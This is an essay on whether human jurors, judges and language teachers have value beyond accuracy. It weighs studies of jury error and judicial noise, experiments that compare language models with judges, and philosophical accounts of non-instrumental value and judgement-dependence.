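# Why human jurors and teachers have value beyond accuracy: non-instrumental arguments for human participation in judgement

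## Accuracy, error and value that does not depend on results

Philosophers and legal scholars who make non-instrumental arguments for human participation in judgement claim that a human juror, judge or teacher contributes something valuable apart from the results of the judging. They are replying to a common argument for artificial intelligence, that machines make fewer mistakes than people. Accuracy in this debate means how often a judgement matches the correct answer, where there is a correct answer independent of the judgement.

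A juror in a burglary trial listens to two days of evidence and then argues about it with eleven strangers. Suppose a machine given the same evidence reaches the correct verdict more often than juries do over many such trials. Suppose also that a program marks essays for an evening Spanish class with fewer slips than the teacher makes, and never gets a rule of grammar wrong. Replacing the juror and the teacher would then produce more right answers. The teacher would lose his wages, but it may be that nobody would lose anything else. Anyone who thinks otherwise needs to say what else would be lost, and cannot do so by pointing to the machines' mistakes, since the machines make fewer than the people they replace.

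### What jurors and language teachers do

Jurors find facts, such as whether the defendant was the man at the back window and whether he had a key. They also apply standards that the law deliberately leaves vague. For example, a woman who hits an intruder has a defence if she used reasonable force, and the jury decides whether the force was reasonable. Finally, jurors pronounce the defendant guilty or not guilty, and the court convicts or releases the defendant on that verdict.

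Language teachers explain grammar, such as why Spanish uses the subjunctive after "I want you to", and correct mistakes, such as "I have seen him yesterday" instead of "I saw him yesterday". They also converse with their students and assess them, sometimes for a certificate that an employer or a university will rely on.

Accuracy fits some of these tasks much better than others. It fits the question of whether the defendant was at the window, which has a correct answer whatever anyone thinks. Whether a blow was reasonable may be different, since some philosophers think that competent people's judgements help to make the answer correct. Pronouncing someone guilty is an act that a person performs in addition to making a finding, which may be true or false. Accuracy fits conversation even less well. A student who describes her weekend in halting Spanish wants a partner who follows and replies,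 and there is no correct reply for the partner to match. So a report that a machine "gets more right" than a juror or a teacher covers only part of the job.

### The argument from human error

The case for the machine has a simple structure:

1. The point of judging is to reach the correct answer.
2. Human beings sometimes reach a wrong answer.
3. The machine reaches a wrong answer less often.
4. So the machine should do the judging.

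Nobody disputes premise 2, but it supports very little by itself. A human judge who errs in one case out of a hundred is still a better choice than a machine that errs in two. Premise 3, which compares human and machine error, is an empirical claim, and someone making a non-instrumental argument can accept it in full.

The "should" in line 4 can express a responsibility. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, the philosopher Christine Susienka (2026) describes the view that people, being fallible, may have a responsibility to hand over some decisions. On that view, a court that keeps its jury does the defendant a disservice. Susienka argues against handing over decisions such as those judges make about defendants and doctors make about patients.

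Many defenders of human judgement dispute premise 3. They argue that an experienced person will catch errors, some disastrous, that a machine misses. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, the legal scholars Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) find this argument plausible for the technology of their day but expect that it "will wear thin" as machines improve. The argument also concedes premise 1, because anyone who keeps jurors as a safeguard against error accepts that their purpose is to reach right answers, and must give them up once they no longer help to do so.

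With premise 3 granted, there are three places left to resist.

One can deny that there is an independent correct answer. If there is none, Premise 1 and the claim that the machine is closer to the correct answer both refer to nothing. This reply works only for some questions. It may work for whether the force used was reasonable, but it fails for who was at the window.

One can also agree that there is a correct answer but deny that reaching it is the *only* point of judging. Premise 1 refers to "the" point, which implies that there is just one. If a trial has several points, a machine might serve one better and another worse, so line 4 no longer follows from the premises above it.

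If the machine is more accurate than juries, a defender of juries can still accept the loss of accuracy and weigh it against the other goods that juries provide. Suppose that juries reach 50 wrong verdicts in every 1,000 and the machine reaches 10. The defender of juries then has to name a good that is worth 40 more wrong verdicts. A defender of the machine may concede that something of value is lost when jurors are replaced, but hold that the 40 additional correct verdicts matter more.

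### Instrumental and non-instrumental value

Instrumental value is the value a thing has because of what it brings about. Money is the usual example. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory*, money is good because it leads to televisions and houses, a television is good because it leads to exciting Sundays of football, and the chain has to end in something that is good for more than what it leads to. *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), another entry in the same encyclopedia, notes that if somebody discovered a shorter route to the final good that skipped a few links, the world would contain no less value than before. Premise 1 treats the juror as a link on the way to a correct verdict, and the machine as a shorter route.

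Non-instrumental value is the value a thing has apart from what it brings about. Many writers call it "intrinsic" value, but that label conflates two distinctions, which the philosopher Christine Korsgaard separated in *Two distinctions in goodness* (1996, first published in 1983). The first is between things people value for their own sakes, which have *final* value, and things they value for the sake of something else, which have *instrumental* value. The second concerns the source of a thing's goodness. A thing has *intrinsic* value if its goodness lies in the thing itself, and *extrinsic* value if its goodness comes from some other source. A thing can therefore be good for its own sake because of its relations to other things. Korsgaard's example is a gorgeously enamelled frying pan, which is good for its own sake because of the role it plays in someone's life. The philosopher Shelly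 Kagan's example is the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation, which has a value that another pen from the same box would lack, even if it wrote just as well.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, argue that things and persons can be valuable for their own sakes because of their relational features. A juror's non-instrumental value could then lie in her relation to the defendant, for instance that both of them live under the law she applies. G. E. Moore, who did much to shape the modern idea of intrinsic value, proposed a test that excludes such relations. He imagined each thing existing "in absolute isolation" and asked whether it would still be good. A person isolated from any defendant, court or fellow citizens would have none of the relations that make her a juror, so if non-instrumental value had to pass Moore's test, this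 case for human participation would fail.

Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, describes a further way to value something. In Langton's example, Rudolph values his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage, rather than simply for its own sake or for its effects, though it may well have some. Korsgaard's distinction between ends and means does not cover this case. Langton therefore treats instrumental value as one kind of extrinsic value, the kind that comes from a thing's effects. On this account, a person might similarly value a human verdict for its tie to the community in whose name the court sits.

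Some philosophers reject relational final value. If a thing is good only because of a relation, they argue, then the relation is what is good, and the thing is good only because the relation requires it. W. D. Ross's view implies that the value lies in the fact that the frying pan plays a certain role, and that the pan itself has only derived value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the premise behind this argument as highly controversial. The dispute makes little practical difference for jurors. Even if the good thing is the fact that a fellow citizen judges the defendant, and the juror has only a derived share in that good, a court still loses it by replacing her with a machine.

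A thing can also have value as part of a larger good. Instrumental values cause some further good, while constitutive values, in the usual terminology, amount to it. A cellist's playing is part of a string quartet's playing, whereas the taxi that gets her there on time only helps to cause it. If the other three musicians replace her with a perfect recording, the audience may hear the same notes, but four people are no longer playing together. *Value and Valuation* reports that the philosopher C. I. Lewis called what a part adds to a whole in this way "contributory value".

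Moore also held that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts, which he called the principle of organic unities. He thought that awareness of a beautiful object has great value, although the awareness by itself and the object unseen have little or none. If he was right, nobody can show that juries are worthless by valuing their parts separately. An afternoon of deliberation may be tedious for every juror and still be part of something valuable. Not all philosophers accept the principle, though, and it can't justify human participation by itself, because a machine in the jury room would also be part of a whole. Someone would still have to describe the whole in question and explain why the part has to be human.

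A philosophy blog post, *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009), separates the question of whether something has final value, or value for its own sake, from the question of whether it is itself the ultimate concern or contributes its value to something larger. Someone who values the evening class in Spanish for its own sake may still care ultimately about the lives of the fifteen people in it, and this does not make the teacher merely a means.

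### Three kinds of procedure

In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls (1999) classified procedures, including the criminal trial, by how they relate to a just outcome.

*Perfect procedural justice* has an independent standard for the right outcome and a procedure that is sure to reach it. For example, suppose several people want to divide a cake equally, so they have one person cut it and take the last piece. The cutter makes the slices equal, because any other division would leave him with a smaller one.

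In *imperfect procedural justice*, there is an independent standard for the correct outcome but no procedure that is sure to meet it. Rawls's example is the criminal trial, where the court should declare the defendant guilty if and only if he committed the offence, but no set of rules will always produce that result. Rawls adds that a court can convict an innocent person even when everyone has followed the law carefully. He attributes such a miscarriage of justice to an unlucky combination of circumstances and finds "no human fault" in it.

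*Pure procedural justice* has no standard for a fair outcome apart from the procedure itself. If people make a series of fair bets, the final distribution of money is fair, whatever it is. The players must actually make the bets, since a distribution is not fair merely because fair betting could have produced it.

According to *Procedural justice*, a scholarly summary in Mandle and Reidy (2014), the justice of the outcomes justifies the procedure in dividing a cake or holding a trial, whereas in bets and lotteries the procedure makes the outcomes just.

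At first sight, Rawls's classification of the criminal trial as imperfect procedural justice seems to support the case for machine judgement. If there is a fact about guilt and the trial exists to find it, a more accurate procedure is a better one, and a machine that never erred would make the trial a case of perfect procedural justice, like Rawls's example of dividing a cake. A language examination looks similar. The candidate should pass if and only if she can, say, follow a lecture in German, and examiners sometimes misjudge this.

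There are two reasons to doubt that conclusion. First, Rawls wrote that the rules of a trial should serve the search for truth in a way "consistent with the other ends of the law", so even in his account accuracy is not the only aim. Second, his classification concerns how an outcome comes to be just, and leaves open whether a procedure has some other value. A defender of juries can agree with Rawls that the defendant is already guilty or innocent before the trial begins, and still think it better for twelve citizens to establish which than for a machine to do so.

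### A test for reasons

Many reasons for keeping human judges turn out to be about error, so it helps to ask whether each one would still hold if the machine's answers were always right.

If a machine never made mistakes, jurors would not be needed to guard against its errors. The objection that a machine cannot answer for a wrong decision would also fail, since there would be no wrong decisions. Susienka separates her concern from the literature on who is accountable for errors, and locates it in a gap that remains "even if the decision is correct". Some reasons for keeping teachers would fail too. A good teacher can tell from a student's face that the student has not understood an explanation, but a machine that was always right about what students had understood would also detect this.

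In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) offer a deontic reason, one based on what people owe each other rather than on results, for keeping some judgements human even when machines are "demonstrably superior in every utilitarian sense". This concession covers speed, cost and public satisfaction as well as accuracy.

Some reasons for keeping human judges would hold even if machines made no errors, but are still instrumental. Suppose that jury service teaches people how the law works. Replacing jurors with a machine that was always right would end those lessons, so this reason does not depend on error. But a free evening course might teach the same things, which would make the jury a replaceable means of teaching them. A reason is non-instrumental only if it would still hold when something else could provide every benefit that the human judge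 provides.

The test needs restating where no answer is correct independently of human judgement, because it is unclear what it would mean for a machine to be always right in such cases. Passing the test also does not show how much a reason matters. A spectator's enjoyment of the ceremony of twelve people filing back into court passes easily, but hardly anyone would accept forty wrong verdicts in a thousand for the sake of it.

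## The argument that machines should judge because humans err

The best argument for machine judgement starts with the innocent defendant, who has more at stake in the accuracy of a trial than anyone else in the courtroom. If juries make more mistakes than a machine would, some of the extra mistakes will probably be convictions of innocent people. A court that knows about the machine but keeps its jury sends those people to prison when it could have avoided this.

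This version of the argument needs only the claim that a state owes innocent people its best available effort not to punish them, which is weaker than the claim that reaching the correct answer is the only point of judging. Someone who thinks trials serve several purposes can accept the weaker claim, but must then explain to an innocent prisoner which of the other purposes justified her ten years in prison. A candidate who loses a university place because an examiner misjudged her German has the same complaint, though the stakes are lower.

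How much force the complaint has depends on how often people err. For criminal trials, nobody knows.

### Measuring jury error

Researchers usually cannot check directly whether a verdict was correct. A DNA test or a later confession sometimes shows that a court convicted the wrong person, but only in the unusual cases where there was something to test or someone willing to confess. Researchers have therefore compared verdicts with a second opinion on the same case.

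For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked American trial judges how juries had decided cases in their courts, and how the judges would have decided those cases on their own. Judge and jury agreed in 78% of the 3,576 criminal trials covered. In 19% the jury was more lenient than the judge would have been, and in 3% it was harsher.

These figures measure disagreement, and estimating error from them takes some assumptions. When the judge and the jury disagree about whether the defendant did it, one of them is wrong, but the figures do not show which. Both may also be wrong when they agree, perhaps because they believed the same lying witness. Still, 22 disagreements in 100 trials mean at least 22 mistakes between judge and jury, so if they are equally reliable, each is wrong at least 11 times.

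Bruce Spencer (2007) developed this reasoning in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, using a later set of American trials in which judges had again recorded their own view. He estimated that the juries were right in no more than 87% of the cases. A more detailed model, which needs stronger assumptions, implied that about one conviction in ten was wrong. Spencer warned that the trials were not a representative sample, so these figures can't be taken as the error rate of American juries in general.

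The floor also holds only if every disagreement is about a fact. Kalven and Zeisel attributed part of the disagreement to jurors' sympathies and their opinion of the law. A judge and a jury may agree about everything the defendant did but disagree about whether the force he used was reasonable. Anyone who counts that as a mistake by one of them is assuming that the question had a correct answer independent of their judgement.

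### Noise

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein make a different case against human judges in their book *Noise* (2021). Bias is error that leans one way, as when a court sentences one ethnic group more harshly than another for the same crime. Noise is unwanted variation between judgements of like cases. The book relates the two to total error by a standard formula from statistics:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

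Suppose the correct sentence for a certain kind of burglary is four years, and one judge gives a burglar two years while another judge gives a second burglar six. The average is four, so there is no bias, but each sentence is off by two years and the mean squared error is 4. The burglar who serves six years gets no benefit from the other's lenient sentence. If both judges had given six years, there would have been no noise and a bias of two years, and the mean squared error would still have been 4. A court system that is right on average can therefore be just as inaccurate as one that is consistently too harsh.

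One of the book's main examples is a 1981 study in which 208 American federal judges set sentences for the same 16 hypothetical cases. They agreed unanimously on whether to impose a prison term in only 3 of the 16. In one fraud case the average sentence was 8.5 years and the longest was life. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on algorithms and judges, cites studies of real asylum and immigration cases that also found extreme variation between judges, even though the courts assigned cases at random. Random assignment gives each judge a similar mix of applicants over time, so a large gap in how often they grant asylum must come from the judges. The review also lists experiments in which judges or jurors showed anchoring (the pull of an irrelevant number mentioned beforehand), hindsight bias and half a dozen other well-known biases.

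Noise, the variation between judgements of the same case, suits the argument from human error because it can be measured without knowing the correct judgement. If one judge gives a man two years and another gives him six for the same crime, at least one of them is wrong, assuming there is one correct sentence. A program that applies one fixed rule has no noise of this kind.

But the argument depends heavily on the word "unwanted" in the definition. If any sentence between three and five years would be acceptable, neither a judge who gives three nor one who gives five has made a mistake about the length. The prisoner given five years may still object that the court treated him worse than a man just like him. That complaint is about equality, and it would hold even if both sentences were correct.

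### Machines and judges on the same cases

Bail decisions are among the few legal judgements that can be checked against an outcome, since a released defendant either returns to court or does not. Much of the research that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review concerns predictions of this sort. The best-known study, by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), trained a program on past bail cases and found that judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk nearly as often as those with a 48% risk. In simulations, following the program could have cut crime by up to 24.7%, or cut jailing by up to 41.9%. The researchers also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions, and it did better than the judges at reducing crime. We would expect this if noise were a large part of the problem, because a model of a judge's general policy leaves out her day-to-day inconsistencies.

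Even here the outcome data are incomplete, because nobody can observe what the jailed defendants would have done if the judge had released them. Kleinberg and colleagues partly addressed this problem by using the random assignment of cases to strict and lenient judges. Other comparisons favored human judges. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) found that a widely used risk tool, the Public Safety Assessment, misclassified more defendants than unaided judges did and was needlessly harsh about cash bail. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, who did not cover courts in which a machine makes the whole decision, call the overall results mixed.

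Two experiments come closer to that. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal against a war crimes conviction, which 31 American federal judges had already decided in an experiment by Spamann and Klöhn. They varied whether the defendant was remorseful or defiant, which they considered legally irrelevant, and whether an earlier decision by the same court favoured upholding or overturning the conviction. The model decided each of the four versions 25 times. It tended to follow precedent, and the defendant's character made no significant difference. The judges tended to favour the remorseful defendant and gave the precedent little weight. When the defendant was remorseful and the precedent was against him, the model upheld the conviction every time, while most of the judges reversed it.

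Each judge also wrote a short explanation. Three of the 31 voted to reverse the conviction after giving reasons for upholding it, while GPT-4o never contradicted its own reasons. Posner and Saran warn against making much of this, because the judges had only an hour and the group was small. It may matter more that none of the judges mentioned sympathy, though it had evidently influenced them as a group.

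In the second experiment, Posner and Saran's *Silicon Formalism* (2026) used GPT-5 to repeat a study by Klerman and Spamann. In that study, 61 federal judges decided whether Kansas or Nebraska law governed the claim of a passenger badly injured in a car accident. A court had put her pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas capped such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska had no cap. Some judges had to apply Wyoming's rule, which selects the state where the accident happened, and others South Dakota's vaguer standard, which selects the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. In all 200 runs, GPT-5 gave the answer that the experimenters had marked as correct. The judges gave it 52% of the time.

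But the judges' departures tended towards the law without the cap, which they chose in 69% of cases although the experimenters marked it correct in only 54%. Posner and Saran suggest that many judges thought it unjust to leave a disfigured woman with a third of her losses, and that South Dakota's standard may even have allowed them to act on that view. If so, the experimenters marked some permissible decisions as errors. This defence works less well for Wyoming, whose rule gave judges no such discretion. When that rule required the cap and the plaintiff was sympathetic, about two thirds of the judges ignored the cap, but this was only a few people because the 61 judges were spread over eight versions of the case.

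Posner and Saran do not conclude that GPT is the better judge. In the war crimes experiment, its decisions resembled those of 91 law students who took the same test, and hardly anyone thinks students judge better than experienced judges. But this inference assumes that judges learn on the job when there is good reason to depart from the law, whereas a critic could say they learn how to get away with departing from it. The experiments cannot settle that dispute, because both sides accept the results and disagree about which decisions are mistakes.

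A mock trial at the University of North Carolina (UNC) in October 2025 raised the same difficulty on a small scale. According to UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025), ChatGPT, Claude and Grok served as the jury in the robbery trial of a fictional Black teenager. Joseph Kennedy, a professor at the school, based the trial on a juvenile case he had defended. In the real case the judge convicted and an appeals court upheld the conviction, according to the school's magazine. Cade's *UNC Law holds mock AI jury* reports that a librarian transcribed the mock trial's testimony in real time and passed it to the models. They discussed the evidence, changed some of their positions in response to each other and, according to Nordstrom's column *The future of automated justice*, agreed to acquit after 13 minutes.

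UNC School of Law had announced the event as an examination of whether AI could reduce bias in criminal justice. The acquittal would be evidence that it could if the real boy was innocent or the case against him was too weak, and evidence of the opposite if the judge was right. The trial established only that the AI jurors and the judge disagreed. Kalven and Zeisel's study of judges and juries had the same limit.

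### Volokh's test of outputs

In *Chief Justice Robots*, the law professor Eugene Volokh (2019) proposes a way to compare human and machine judges that doesn't require a list of correct answers. He imagines a contest named after John Henry, the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. A program and, say, ten average performers in some field carry out the same ten tasks, and a panel of experts rates the work without knowing who or what produced it. If the program does at least as well as the average human, Volokh considers it good enough to take over the job.

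Volokh's Ordinary Schlub Criterion compares a program with the average performer, because that is whom it would replace. John Henry beat the steam drill, but the railway could not hire a whole crew of workers as good as him. The relevant average depends on the job, so a program proposed for the Supreme Court would have to match experienced appellate judges.

The panel would rate legal opinions by how persuasive they are. Volokh reasons that a program able to write winning briefs could write the best argument for each possible outcome of a case, compare them, and issue the most persuasive one as its ruling. He does not apply this test to findings of fact, presumably because a persuasive account of what happened may be false. Persuasiveness can also mislead on questions of law, because a panel of lawyers who share a mistaken view will find it persuasive. Volokh replies that experts who are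 persuaded by an argument for a result have concluded that the result is correct. A court has no better way to assess a human judge's opinions.

Volokh's proposal rests on the principle that people should consider the output of a process and ignore the method. He writes that if a system reliably produces sound opinions, "we should accept it". His test applies this principle by using a blind panel, since experts who do not know who wrote an opinion cannot give any weight to its authorship. Suppose that a woman's daughter and a machine each write her a birthday letter, and a panel of novelists picks the machine's as the better letter. The panel may well be right about the prose, but its choice does not show which letter the woman has reason to want. If a verdict is valuable partly because a person gave it, Volokh's test cannot measure that part of its value.

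Volokh can fairly answer that verdicts aren't birthday letters, and that someone has to say what this further value is.

### The better decision argument

Aziz Huq went through the likely candidates in a 2020 article, *A Right to a Human Decision*, and rejected all of them as grounds for such a right. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese sets out and endorses Huq's reasoning in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, whose title gave the argument its usual name. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, reconstructs it in order to attack it. In outline it runs as follows:

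1. Human judgement is already present in every machine decision, because people chose the program's data and its goals. So a right to a human decision must mean a right to human judgement at a particular moment, after the machine has classified the person.
2. Each principle that people cite in favour of such a right turns out to require a decision with a certain quality, such as being unbiased or well explained.
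3. Whether a machine's decisions can have that quality is a technical question, and human decisions often lack it.
4. So the principle supports a right to whichever decision has more of the quality, whether a person or a machine makes it.

Most of the work happens at step 2, and Huq does it one principle at a time.

Huq answers the common objection that a machine cannot tell a defendant why it decided against him by pointing out that the state often gives no reasons either. Police officers stop people in the street without a written justification, the US Supreme Court turns away most appeals without comment, and legislatures change millions of lives without having to explain themselves. Even when a court does give reasons, a defendant with no legal training may find them as baffling as an algorithm's output, and Huq writes that "for all practical purposes, both are black boxes". The judges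 who were swayed by sympathy and never mentioned it support his argument.

Cox adds that an entirely honest judge has a similar problem. A judge may be unsure which of two theories of her role is correct, and rule for the plaintiff because both favour him. Her written opinion will probably present one line of reasoning, and a reader cannot tell from it how confident she was in that reasoning or how she would decide a case in which the theories diverged. If the objection to machines is that their stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the decision, it applies to her as well.

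Huq argues similarly about fairness. Human judges are biased too, and Huq doubts that their biases are easier to remove. A programmer can in principle find a bias in an algorithm and correct for it mathematically, which nobody can do with a magistrate. So when an algorithm treats one group worse than another, Huq proposes improving the algorithm.

Dignity seems a harder case, since many people feel it is degrading to have a machine decide their fate. Huq points to what happens in an overworked welfare office or criminal court, where a stranger with power over you looks through your failings, often in public and in a hurry, and may simply dislike you. He suggests that an "impersonal and non-judgmental" machine might be better for a person's dignity. He also thinks the wish to deal with a human being may reflect what people are used to, and predicts that what strikes them today as dehumanizing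 will seem "merely sensible and mundane" to their children. Coglianese gives the example of eBay, where customers whose disputes went through an automated system were more likely to come back than customers who never had a dispute.

Huq does not want to automate everything. He concedes that machines may do worse than people at decisions that involve fundamental choices of value, and he thinks people are owed a "well-calibrated" decision that takes account of due process, privacy and equality. But Cox notes that he wrote before language models could produce competent moral and legal argument, and she doubts that his exception for choices of value will last if it depended on what machines could do in 2020. Coglianese goes further than Huq and expects that people may one day stop demanding human decisions and start claiming a right to machine ones.

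Huq's argument is strong against the defences of human judges it addresses. People may defend human judges because they explain themselves, treat people alike, or make people feel respected, but a human judge may lack these qualities and a machine may have them.

### Who knows what "better" is?

Cox objects to the argument on different grounds. She writes that saying people have a right to a better decision is "cold comfort" when there is a great deal of uncertainty about what a better decision is. Her subject is normative uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what one ought to do rather than about the facts.

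Bail decisions show that the problem is practical. A program can estimate that a defendant has a 35% chance of reoffending, but no amount of data can determine whether 35% is enough to jail someone. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore call the choice of threshold normative. They also describe a mathematical limit on fairness. When two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect program generally cannot meet two popular standards at once: that its "high risk" label should be equally reliable for both groups, and that its error rates should be the same for both. Someone has to decide which standard matters more before anyone can say which program is fairer.

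Designers usually respond by making a choice and building it into the machine. Cox calls this "just picking" and argues that it is irrational. She imagines a program called Chief Justice Robot, whose designers are undecided between two theories of how a judge ought to decide cases and install the one they find more plausible.

In her first example, the designers give the favoured theory a probability of 51% and its rival 49%. Under the favoured theory a ruling for either party is acceptable, but under the rival only a ruling for the plaintiff is right. Someone who considers both theories will rule for the plaintiff, since that ruling is acceptable whichever theory is true. But a robot given only the favoured theory may well rule for the defendant, which carries a 49% risk of being wrong and has no benefit.

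The second example concerns the stakes. Under the favoured theory, which has a probability of 90%, ruling for the plaintiff is a minor mistake. Under the rival theory, which has a probability of 10%, ruling for the defendant is a huge one. If a minor mistake has a seriousness of 1 and a huge mistake 100, the expected seriousness is 0.9 for a ruling for the plaintiff and 10 for a ruling for the defendant. The robot will rule for the defendant anyway. The figures 1 and 100 are illustrative, and Cox warns that there may be no common scale for comparing the seriousness of mistakes across rival theories. Philosophers have not solved that problem, so nobody can simply program the solution.

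Cox therefore wants to replace the question of who decides better with the question of how much to decide at once, which she calls the scope of choice. Installing a rule in a machine settles thousands of future cases in advance. This suits driving, where there is no time to reflect and even human drivers rely on rules of thumb, such as not swerving for squirrels. It may suit courts badly, because courts exist to decide hard cases, and a litigant may reveal something about her situation that should change the judge's mind about which theory is right.

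Cox's reply seriously weakens step 3, which treats the remaining difficulties as technical, but it does much less to show that human beings should judge. Cox acknowledges that engineers are already working on machines that stay uncertain about their objectives, and neither of her examples would apply to a machine that weighed rival theories case by case. Huq could welcome that as a better machine. Cox's objection to hardwired machines is also instrumental by the test in the previous section, because it is that they will decide some cases wrongly. It would no longer apply if a machine's answers were always right, including its answers about what ought to be done.

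### When the standard moves

Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman raise a problem for comparisons of this kind in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019). They distinguish equitable justice, in which a judge uses moral discretion to fit the decision to the case, from "codified justice", which prefers standard treatment to discretion. Machines are good at codified justice, and Re and Solow-Niederman argue that their use as judges will encourage people to value it more highly, because machine judges will be efficient and will at least look impartial. Cox cites them for the point that the availability of machine judges may by itself change what people prefer.

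If that is right, the standard for a better decision shifts towards whatever the machines supply. In a survey twenty years after their introduction, the public might rate machine verdicts as more just than the old human ones, and Coglianese's prediction would have come true. That would not show that the change was an improvement, because people could equally have stopped noticing something they used to care about. Huq's remark about what the next generation will find mundane has the same weakness, because people can get used to bad changes as well as good ones.

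Re and Solow-Niederman forecast a shift in values, which isn't automatically a loss. Many people once thought it natural for a judge to go easier on a gentleman than on a labourer, and the spread of a more standardised idea of justice helped to end that. But if the forecast is right, we can't settle the matter by waiting to see what people come to prefer.

### Reasons that mention the judge

Huq's method works on any good that one can describe without saying who decides, such as "a decision free of racial bias", "a decision with honest reasons" or "a decision that leaves the loser feeling that the court heard him". Each description leaves open whether a person or a machine would be better at making such a decision.

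Greater accuracy would not enable a machine to provide some of the goods that human judges provide. If it matters to a defendant that the people who judge her live under the law they apply to her, a machine cannot meet that requirement by becoming better calibrated. The same holds if a verdict is supposed to be a community's own condemnation of a crime, or if the good belongs to the jurors, who take part in governing their country by sitting in judgement. Similarly, a program cannot satisfy a student's wish to talk with someone who grew up speaking Spanish by becoming better at conversation. In some matters, competent people's judgements also help to make an answer correct. The argument that machines would make better decisions then faces a different difficulty, because the standard for "better" already depends on the people whom the machine would replace.

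Posner ended a lecture in April 2026 by saying that where the two sides of a case are evenly matched, he wants a person rather than a language model to "flip the coin", so that people can argue about the result, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* In such a case neither decision is better than the other, so the preference for a human has to rest on something other than the quality of the decision.

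However, it is easy to define a good so that only a human judge can provide it. Someone could insist on a verdict from a left-handed judge, which no machine could provide either. Huq suspects that the demand for a human is of this sort, "little more than an aesthetic preference" about how to deal with officials, and he doubts that a preference can support a right. So a defender of human judges has to explain why it matters that a person provides the good, and why a defendant whom a machine would have acquitted should care.

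## When human judgement helps to settle what is correct, in law and in language

The argument from human error works only if there are correct answers that do not depend on anyone's judgement, and some matters may not have them. A matter is judgement-dependent if competent people's judgements help to make an answer correct rather than merely detect it. Colour is the usual example. If everyone with normal eyesight looks at a tomato in good light and judges it red, it is hard to see how a machine could prove them all wrong. If "reasonable force" and "correct English" are judgement-dependent in the same way, a machine can at best match the people whose judgements set the standard.

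### Plato's question and Wright's conditions

In Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, Socrates and a religious expert named Euthyphro agree that the gods love all pious actions and no others. Socrates then asks whether the gods love these actions because they are pious, or whether the actions are pious because the gods love them. Comparing the pious actions with the actions the gods love would not help, because they are the same actions. Wherever people's judgements match the facts, we can similarly ask whether something is correct because people judge it so, or whether they judge it so because it is correct.

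The philosopher Crispin Wright proposed a way to tell which, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* explains it with colours and shapes. Wright starts from a formula that both sides can accept:

If conditions C hold, then (x is red ↔ a suitable observer judges that x is red).

The double arrow means "if and only if". The conditions describe a good opportunity to judge, in which the observer has normal eyesight, understands the word "red" and is paying attention, and the object is close by, in full view and in good light.

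Wright puts the conditions at the front of the formula because meeting them can change an object's colour. Suppose a red chameleon is sitting on a green carpet in a dark room, and will turn green as soon as someone switches on the light. If "red" meant "would look red in good light", the chameleon would not be red even in the dark. With the conditions at the front, the formula applies only when they hold, so it implies nothing about the chameleon in the dark.

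The formula alone does not answer Plato's question. For Wright, judgements make things red, and do not just track which things are red, only if the formula meets four further conditions:

1. Anyone who has the concept can know that the formula is true just by thinking about it (the *a priori* condition).
2. The description of C is informative, and does not amount to "whatever it takes to get the answer right" (*substantiality*).
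3. The description of C does not presuppose any facts about which things are red (*independence*).
4. Nothing explains the first three points better than the idea that the judgements determine the facts (the *extremal* condition).

Red meets all four conditions, but square does not, because a surface is square if its sides and angles measure correctly, and we know only from experience that careful looking matches measurement. Pain meets the first three conditions but fails the fourth. People are reliable about their own pain because they feel it, and a creature that can't form judgements can still be in pain.

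People can still be wrong about things that depend on human judgement. A colour-blind man looking at a car under a street lamp can be wrong about its colour. Tomatoes would also stay red if everyone became colour-blind tomorrow, because Wright ties colour to the judgements of observers as they actually are.

### Sorting a jury's questions

A whole town can be wrong about who fired a shot, so judgement-dependence is no reason to have human jurors decide it. Many trials are mostly about factual questions like this one.

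Other questions refer openly to what people think. The best-known example comes from *Miller v. California* (1973), in which the U.S. Supreme Court heard the appeal of a man whom a jury had convicted of mailing unsolicited sexually explicit material. The trial court had told the jurors to apply the "contemporary community standards" of California. Under the test the Supreme Court adopted, a work is obscene only if the average person, applying such standards, would find that it appeals to a "prurient" (roughly, unhealthy) interest in sex. It must also depict sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

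Four years later, in *Smith v. United States* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court considered who sets these standards. Smith had mailed pornographic magazines and films from Des Moines to two small Iowa towns at the request of undercover postal inspectors. Iowa did not then prohibit distributing such material to adults, and Smith argued that this showed what the community would accept. The prosecution offered no evidence of obscenity except the materials themselves. The Court upheld his conviction, holding that a state legislature could not declare what the community's standards were, any more than it could "freeze a jury to one definition of reasonableness". Jurors could draw on their own knowledge of the average person's views.

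This comes close to writing judgement-dependence into law. If people in southern Iowa became more tolerant, a film could stop being patently offensive there without changing. But the judgements that count are the community's, and jurors have to estimate them. The Court treated the matter as a question of fact and said that jurors must consider the entire community instead of relying on their own reactions, so a jury that misjudges the community's views gets the answer wrong.

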